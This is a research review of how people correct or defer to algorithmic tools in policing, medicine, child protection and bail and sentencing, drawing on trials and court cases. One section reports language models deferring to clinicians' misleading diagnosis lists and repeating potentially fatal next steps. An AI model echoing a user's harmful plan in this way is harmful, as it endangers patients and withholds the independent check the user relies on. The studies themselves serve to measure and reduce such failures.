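In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data-protection regulator, Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told her office earlier, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

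The laboratory did not test the crucial question of whether human review removes the bias, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. The software picks a face out of 19 million because it looks like the suspect, so an officer who compares the two pictures and sees a strong resemblance has learned much less than it feels like. For the same reason, a radiologist learns little when the AI reports a shadow that the radiologist has already seen. The useful checks are those that don't depend on the face, such as where the person was at the time.

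To cancel out the disparity, officers would also have to review matches much more strictly for some groups than for others. If they accept the same share of false positives for every group, the disparity carries over unchanged into the investigation. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produce about 25 times as many false positives as searches for Black men. Officers would therefore have to accept false positives for Black women at about one twenty-fifth of the rate for Black men.

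The difference matters more when few of the people police search for are in the database. Suppose only one in ten is. At 0.80, in 1,000 searches for white women, the software would find the right person 99 times and return only wrong names about once. In 1,000 searches for Black women, it would also find the right person 99 times, but it would return only wrong names 89 times. An officer who had learned from searches for white women that a match is nearly always right would trust matches for Black women far too much.

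By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match.

### From a false match to an arrest

Reporters have linked more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States to face recognition in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The arguments reported in the cases below are about what officers did with a match, not whether the software was less accurate for the suspect's group. They matter here because officers' checks are supposed to stop a biased tool from doing harm.

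The Florida man, Dillon, is suing over his arrest for an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Waagmeester (2026), in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*, dates the face match to 2023 and the arrest to eight months later, so the arrest was not rushed. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Dillon, alleges that the application for the arrest warrant left out most of the evidence against the match. The picture run through the software was poor. A search of licence-plate cameras indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived hundreds of miles away in Fort Myers. He had distinctive features that the suspect lacked, and he denied being there.

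These are allegations from a complaint, not a court's findings. If they are true, the police had independent evidence that the judge who was asked for a warrant never saw. That removes a safeguard, because a judge can't correct an error that the application conceals.

Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated another case, in which Jacksonville sheriff's officers arrested a 38-year-old man, whom she calls Nick, for something he had not done. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the record expunged, but a police report survived. A false match can therefore keep doing harm after everyone accepts that it was false, and a false positive rate does not measure any of this harm.

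In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit over an arrest that followed a face recognition match, as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in the town of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and he spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also held that Kilmer does not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits.

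The ruling settles a principle but doesn't establish the facts, because at this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if the allegations were true. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. No court has yet found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and he denies wrongdoing. The city of Fargo, North Dakota, faces a separate lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match.

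Police have fared better so far in an Ohio prosecution, *State v. Tolbert*. A trial court threw out evidence from a search after a detective applied for the warrant without disclosing that face recognition was involved. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, an appeals court reversed the order in September 2025 and sent the case back. The two cases raise different questions, since Osorio wants damages for an arrest and Tolbert wanted to keep evidence out of a trial. Neither decision binds courts in other states.

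According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy of treating a match only as a lead, never as proof of identity, but one detective was enough to defeat it. In Britain, the Home Office relies on essentially the same rule to protect people from a bias it knows about.

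## Do errors by language-model assistants affect doctors in the same way?

Most of the tools described so far return a mark, a score or a label, whereas a language model such as ChatGPT writes paragraphs that may list possible diagnoses, argue for and against each one and suggest what to do next. Errors in this text can mislead doctors much as a wrong mark does, but written advice can go wrong in more ways. In some of the newest studies, doctors' decisions also seem to have suffered more from not using good advice than from following bad advice.

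### Many claims in one answer

A written answer may contain a dozen claims, so it can name the correct disease but misreport a symptom and leave out the one urgent test. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 of these encounters but included an actively harmful recommendation in 115. So in at least 101 encounters, the advice followed the guidelines overall and still contained something harmful.

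Language-model assistants also have no threshold to adjust. A hospital can change the model's instructions instead, but the effect is harder to predict. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) found that prompts encouraging complete answers improved general-purpose models but made specialised medical tools worse.

The NOHARM benchmark measures both what models wrongly recommend and what they leave out. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each plausible action from 1 to 9, according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A plan contains an error if it omits an action rated 7 or higher, or recommends one rated 3 or lower. The error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme score.

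Plans from 20 recent language models and four medical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than even the worst system's.

These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the plan as complete. The real danger is probably smaller, because many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may provide without a reminder, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. But omissions are hard to catch, because a doctor reading a fluent plan has to think of the missing test unprompted, whereas a radiologist whose tool misses a tumour still has the image to search.

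A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the rest of the advice is sound. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 96 cardiology admissions to several AI systems, releasing the evidence in the order the hospital had obtained it. Of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The typical failures were omitting something urgent and settling on a diagnosis too soon. The systems ranged from GPT-5.6 Sol to a small open model, so the average probably overstates the rate for the best of them.

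### The doctor's question shapes the answer

A language model's answer depends on what the doctor types, whereas mammography software analyses the same scan whoever is reading it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a case report on the use of ChatGPT around surgery, describes a team that asked about a patient on blood thinners without mentioning that the dose was a low, preventive one. ChatGPT cited studies of patients on full treatment doses, which made its answer wrong for this patient even if everything in it was true. The team concluded that the current treatment should continue, but a consulting team noticed the mismatch.

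Doctors can also steer a model by telling it what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked on a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

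When the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models named that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When the list left it out, they named it 5.4 points less often. The misleading lists also included harmful next steps, which the models sometimes repeated as their own advice. The average conceals large differences:

| Model | Change in naming the correct diagnosis after a misleading list | Potentially fatal steps repeated |
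|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 points | 11% |

When the model repeats a doctor's correct diagnosis, the doctor learns nothing new, so the gain from expert lists is less useful than it looks. Misleading lists do more harm than the loss alone suggests, because a model that repeats a doctor's mistake can no longer help correct it.

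Two simple changes helped. When told in the prompt that the clinician was uncertain, three of the newer models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones. Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the harmful steps that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. A doctor who asks only once can't tell whether the model would usually give that answer.

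Correcting the model can create new errors. In a further test, Chen and colleagues stopped their AI systems at the first mistake. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of these mistakes, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But a new potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. A doctor who has corrected the model therefore still has to check its next recommendation.

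### Doctors who received planted errors

The clearest test of whether errors in a language model's advice mislead doctors is a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

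The physicians who received unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, it was 14.0 points.

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three cases, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points overall would be about 29 points on those three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

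However, nobody in the trial worked without AI. Part of the gap is therefore the loss of good advice, and the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. It shows only that the tool's errors still affected physicians after 20 hours of training, even when they were free to ignore the tool.

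It is still unclear whether fluent prose misleads people more than a mark or a score does. Sánchez calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model contained errors but still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

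Advice on what to do can also mislead a doctor who has judged the case correctly. In a simulation, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*) had 20 radiology residents read text descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description came with an estimated cancer risk and a short interpretation, presented as AI output. The estimate was deliberately wrong in half of the 300 readings.

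Wrong estimates lowered the share of correct management plans from 84.0% to 67.3%. Nearly all of the drop came from the ten junior residents, whose share fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the senior residents' share barely changed. When the estimate for a cancer was too low, the junior residents chose the right plan 48% of the time, compared with 92% when it was correct.

Despite the AI's wrong estimates, residents chose the right BI-RADS category in 93 of 150 readings. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they still chose the management plan that matched the wrong estimate. A doctor who recognises a suspicious finding can therefore still put the patient at risk by deferring to the AI about what to do.

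Dusunceli Atman and colleagues go further and argue that plans are more vulnerable than categories, since residents gave the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of readings. That figure doesn't fit their totals. Residents chose the right plan 101 times, and at most 75 of those readings also had the right category, so at least 26 (17% of all readings) had the wrong one. It is also unknown how many of the 18 would have chosen the wrong plan without an AI estimate.

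### A first or a second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI analyses a case first. They customised GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and to criticise both. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

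| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors anchor on an AI answer they see first, and anchoring on a model that scores 87% will usually help. The result doesn't establish that this order is safer, because the trial had no planted errors to show what happens when the model is wrong.

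Asking the AI second also has a weakness. In this trial, the AI often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when it answered second. The next steps it suggested also included all of the doctor's in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when it answered first.

Doctors in the second-opinion group answered before and after consulting the AI. Their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. On a four-point scale, the gains totalled 102 points and the losses 13. Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the case rather than from the AI's advice.

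A year earlier, a standard language model had made little difference to physicians' scores on the same cases. In that 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to their customised design. They may be right, but familiarity with AI could also explain some of the improvement, because 32% of the doctors in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs.

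### A language model in ordinary clinics

The Kenyan tool, AI Consult, has the best evidence from real patients. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic records. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. The model, GPT-4o in the trial below, reads their notes during the visit and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or dangerous.

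In the review of 1,469 records, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. That share is worrying because the tool's safety depends on clinicians rejecting bad advice. But in 118 encounters, a risk in the clinician's original notes was gone from the final version. The tool may therefore have prevented more harm than it caused, although these counts don't show how serious each risk was.

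*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Most of its researchers came from Penda Health and OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment could reverse the result because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across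 clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, while at another they saw 90 of 675.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers judged the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans better, and they attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool. But most patients in primary care recover anyway, so even a real improvement in decisions may prevent few treatment failures.

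The trial also provides a rare count of good advice that clinicians did not fully use. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 82 neutral or unsafe alerts, the other 634 unjustified responses were to good advice. In this sample, clinicians failed to use good advice properly far more often than they followed bad advice.

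### When doctors override a better model

If a model is right more often than a doctor, the doctor can harm patients by repeatedly overriding it. Most studies of automation bias address the opposite concern, that people rely too much on automated advice.

Wu and colleagues' study includes a randomised test in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with ordinary resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below many of the models working alone. They averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the model and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their answers. Their own plans combined with everything GPT-5.4 suggested would have scored higher than either alone.

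That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the physicians. Language models generated the list of possible actions that the specialists rated, and a busy doctor may not write down every routine step. A similar concern applies to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, a study partly by the AI's developer. Its 100-point scale measures how fully a written plan meets expert requirements, not how patients fare. The 250 physicians scored 12.9 points higher with the AI than unaided, but the AI's own plans scored 19.1 points higher than the aided physicians' plans.

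Diagnosis is easier to score, and the gap between AI and physicians can be very large. In Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science*, its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

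Suppose doctors with these skills saw the AI's answers to 100 of the hard cases, and that their errors were unrelated to the AI's. Only the AI would be right in about 53 cases, and only the doctor in 6. If the doctors adopted correct advice and resisted incorrect advice at the rates in the CORA study, about 64% each, they would wrongly reject the AI's answer 19 times and rightly reject it 4 times. They would get 68 diagnoses right, nearly twice as many as without the AI but 15 fewer than if they had always followed it.

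The new study answers one objection to its predecessor. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that an earlier MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, pointed out that the comparison included only 21 physicians, who couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the 2026 study the physicians had reference materials and still did far worse than the model. Models have also done well outside simulations. In another *Science* study, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency-department cases.

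Simulated cases can show whether the AI or physicians are better at choosing questions and tests and interpreting the answers, because both face the same cases and the correct diagnoses are known. They can't show how well either would do with a patient who forgets a symptom or gives a confusing account. The journal's cases are also puzzles selected for their difficulty, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The study compared the AI with physicians, so it doesn't show when a physician who sees the AI's answer should reject it.

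Doctors are most likely to be right to override a model when they have information it doesn't. The consultants in the blood-thinner case could see that ChatGPT's advice was wrong because they knew the dose, even if they were no better than ChatGPT at diagnosis.

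## Do judges and child-protection staff correct the tool's errors?

Judges and child-protection staff usually know things that a risk score leaves out, such as what a caller said or what a defence lawyer learned about a defendant's family. In one American county, child-protection staff made good decisions about many families even though a software fault had given them the wrong scores. Judges also often depart from the scores, but most don't seem to decide better when they do.

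### A software fault in Allegheny County

When someone calls the Allegheny County hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, workers have had a tool that searches county records on everyone connected with the call, including their past contact with child welfare, the courts and mental-health services. For each child, it estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home and the risk that somebody will call about the child again. It converts both risks to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

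Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers had seen with the scores that the tool should have shown them. Most were equal or close, but a few were more than 12 points apart. It would be unethical to plant such errors in reports about real children, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to them. The study covers 11,802 referrals, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

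The workers had not been ignoring the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among referrals that deserved the mandatory label on the correct data, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet they did not follow the scores blindly:

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
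| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other referrals shown a score of 11–15 | about 30% |

Workers were best at catching scores that were too low. They investigated referrals that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate even when the removal score they saw was more than 12 points too low. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When workers chose to investigate referrals with scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of the cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

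They corrected overestimates less well. At the top of the scale, they investigated fewer of the families whose scores were too high, but the gap was modest. It was somewhat larger than the nine points in the table, because the 66% includes the mistaken labels. Lower down the scale, there was no such clear pattern, so the fault may have led to some needless investigations. The need for a supervisor's approval can't explain this, because approval was required only at the top, where workers did correct some overestimates. A more likely reason is that wrongly dismissing a high score could leave a child in danger, while the harm from an unnecessary investigation is less visible.

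De-Arteaga and colleagues point to three things that helped the workers. They had heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could open the original records, which held the correct information even where the tool had received a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. Workers hired later might not develop that skill.

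It isn't clear whether workers recognised that the scores were wrong. A worker who forms an opinion from the call and the records, then lets the score shift it a little, will investigate many high-risk families with low scores without ever suspecting a fault. This protects children just as well as spotting the error would, but only if the worker's own information is good. Here the tool had the wrong data, and the right data were in the county's own system. The study is much weaker evidence about tools that have the right data but weigh them badly, because the tool's own corrected score was used as the right answer.

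### A randomised trial of a bail score

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The risk score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even.

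Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled:

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

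In this trial, the judge's decisions agreed with the score 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and about 70% of the time when the judge didn't, so showing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The 75.5% figure overstates the tool's influence, since the judge would have made most of those decisions anyway. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judges' decisions, mistakenly gives 70% as how often judges in the trial followed the score.

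To test whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to define a wrong decision, which they based on what the person would do if released on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives, because nobody sees how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is an example of the selective labels problem.

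Random assignment gets around part of this problem. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets one, which is a correct decision, or gets cash bail, which is a false positive. If the share of correct signature bonds goes up, the share of false positives has to go down by the same amount:

change in false positives = −(change in correct signature bonds)

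*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of the trial, reports that without the score, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime. With the score, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did. False positives therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although their total number is unknown. False negatives fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

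The study may understate the tool's effect because the same judge decided cases with and without the score, and what the judge learned from the scored cases could have influenced the others. The study also defines errors narrowly. It counts cash bail as the right decision even when the person would commit a crime with or without it.

The judge did better than the tool would have alone, mainly because the tool would have produced more false positives. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. This doesn't show that the judge was better at identifying risky people, because a tool can rank people accurately by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. A more lenient judge would then produce fewer false positives without knowing more about the individuals.

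### Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who don't

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates a judge's skill from the judge's leniency. It studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, it compares the results with what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. If fewer of those people would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse.

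Judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if freed. Cases reach judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behaviour of people whom lenient judges release therefore suggests how some of the people whom stricter judges jail would have behaved. The estimates depend on extending this pattern to people whom few judges release, but several ways of doing so gave similar results.

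On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study included only 62 judges, so only about six beat the algorithm, and findings about what sets them apart are tentative.

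The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

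This result and the Dane County result are compatible. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Dane County comparison allowed the tool's recommendations to be harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm could therefore perform worse than a judge at its own threshold but better if the threshold were set to match the judge's release rate. The two studies also examined different tools in different courts.

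### Overrides for reasons other than risk

Angelova and colleagues could treat overrides as predictions because the law in the city they studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have other legitimate aims, such as fitting the punishment to the crime. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the score changed sentences but did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety. In a 2019 version of the paper, they found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

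The judges departed from the tool's recommendations systematically, which suggests they had other goals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended. If a judge thinks a young offender deserves a second chance, a high risk score is no reason to change that view, even if the score is accurate. In a simulation, following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes therefore depends partly on how one weighs those two outcomes.

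A recommendation can also affect judges even when it gives them no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already hear whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The calculation of risk stayed the same. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should not have changed the decisions of those who were already using it.

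Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%. Part of the increase came from judges who had not looked at the risk level before the law made discussing it compulsory. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Judges made these decisions over the phone in a few minutes and could override the recommendation with a couple of words, such as "flight risk".

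Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can say that the law recommended it. The data fit this account but don't rule out others, such as respect for the legislature's wishes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) offers some further support. It found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the pressure led judges to follow the tool more often without making their decisions noticeably safer.

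### Overrides and race

In Kentucky, Albright found that judges refused the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Geography also contributed, since judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, according to an earlier version of this research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. A gap between Black and white defendants could therefore grow across the state even if every judge treated both groups alike.

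Sentencing studies found a similar pattern in Virginia, where departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Ho in which judges more often denied Black defendants the alternatives to jail that the tool recommended. Black defendants received 6% less probation than similar white defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. The same tool narrowed the gap between men and women. Unequal override rates alone don't prove prejudice, because judges see facts that a score omits, and those facts may differ between groups. But the rates do show that judges' decisions may treat two groups unequally even when the tool treats them equally.

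Overrides did not widen racial gaps everywhere. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, investigations became slightly less common for Black children and slightly more common for white children. Workers were about as likely to follow the mandatory label for both groups, and the wealth of a family's neighbourhood made no apparent difference. In Dane County, showing the judge the score had no significant effect on errors for either white or non-white arrestees. A March 2024 version of the trial paper, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports that following the tool alone would have led to needless cash bail more often for non-white arrestees than for white ones. The researchers did not find this disparity in the judge's decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the most accurate judges also made fairer decisions than the algorithm.

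The direction of the overrides may explain some of the difference. In Kentucky and in both sentencing studies, the tool recommended leniency for low-risk people, and the damage came from judges who refused it. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and about 70% of the judge's overrides were towards leniency when the judge could see the score. Those overrides could spare non-white arrestees some of the tool's extra false positives. This pattern is only plausible because there are so few places to compare, but it suggests that courts should track harsher and more lenient overrides separately.

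### Why are the effects in court smaller than in medicine?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the medical experiments, by contrast, false labels made radiologists overlook tumours they would normally have found. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and most of their evidence comes from the United States. They also don't discuss Albright's study, in which a recommendation had a large effect.

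One of the effects that the review calls small might matter a good deal if it were real. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies that the review cites, Viljoen and colleagues found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment. A court that had been jailing 40% of defendants would then jail about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller. The Dane County trial better supports the conclusion that the effects are small, although it tested only one tool in one county.

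Part of the contrast comes from what the studies measure. In the medical experiments, researchers choose cases in which the AI is wrong and count how often doctors follow it. Most court studies measure the average effect of all the advice, right and wrong together. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge could not see the score, and showing the score reduced these disagreements by nearly a fifth. If the tool was right in half of the decisions that changed, showing the score would have corrected about 28 decisions in every 1,000 cases and made another 28 wrong. The total number of errors would have stayed the same, so a null result can't rule out automation bias.

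Still, the judge in Dane County seems to have been harder to influence than the doctors. In the CORA study of dermatology questions, when either the physician or the AI, but not both, was right at first, physicians gave up their own answer at least 58% of the time. The judge's net shift was nearly a fifth. The comparison is rough, because the CORA study recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice, while the Dane County study compared two groups of cases.

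In Maryland, judges sometimes received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated from official guidelines. The mistakes were human, but they resemble the fault in Allegheny County. Albright cites a study of these errors by Bushway, Owens and Piehl as showing that the wrong recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. This is roughly the reverse of what the call workers did. Part of the reason may be that a defendant has a lawyer who can object to an excessive sentence, whereas nobody speaks for the family when a call worker reads a score.

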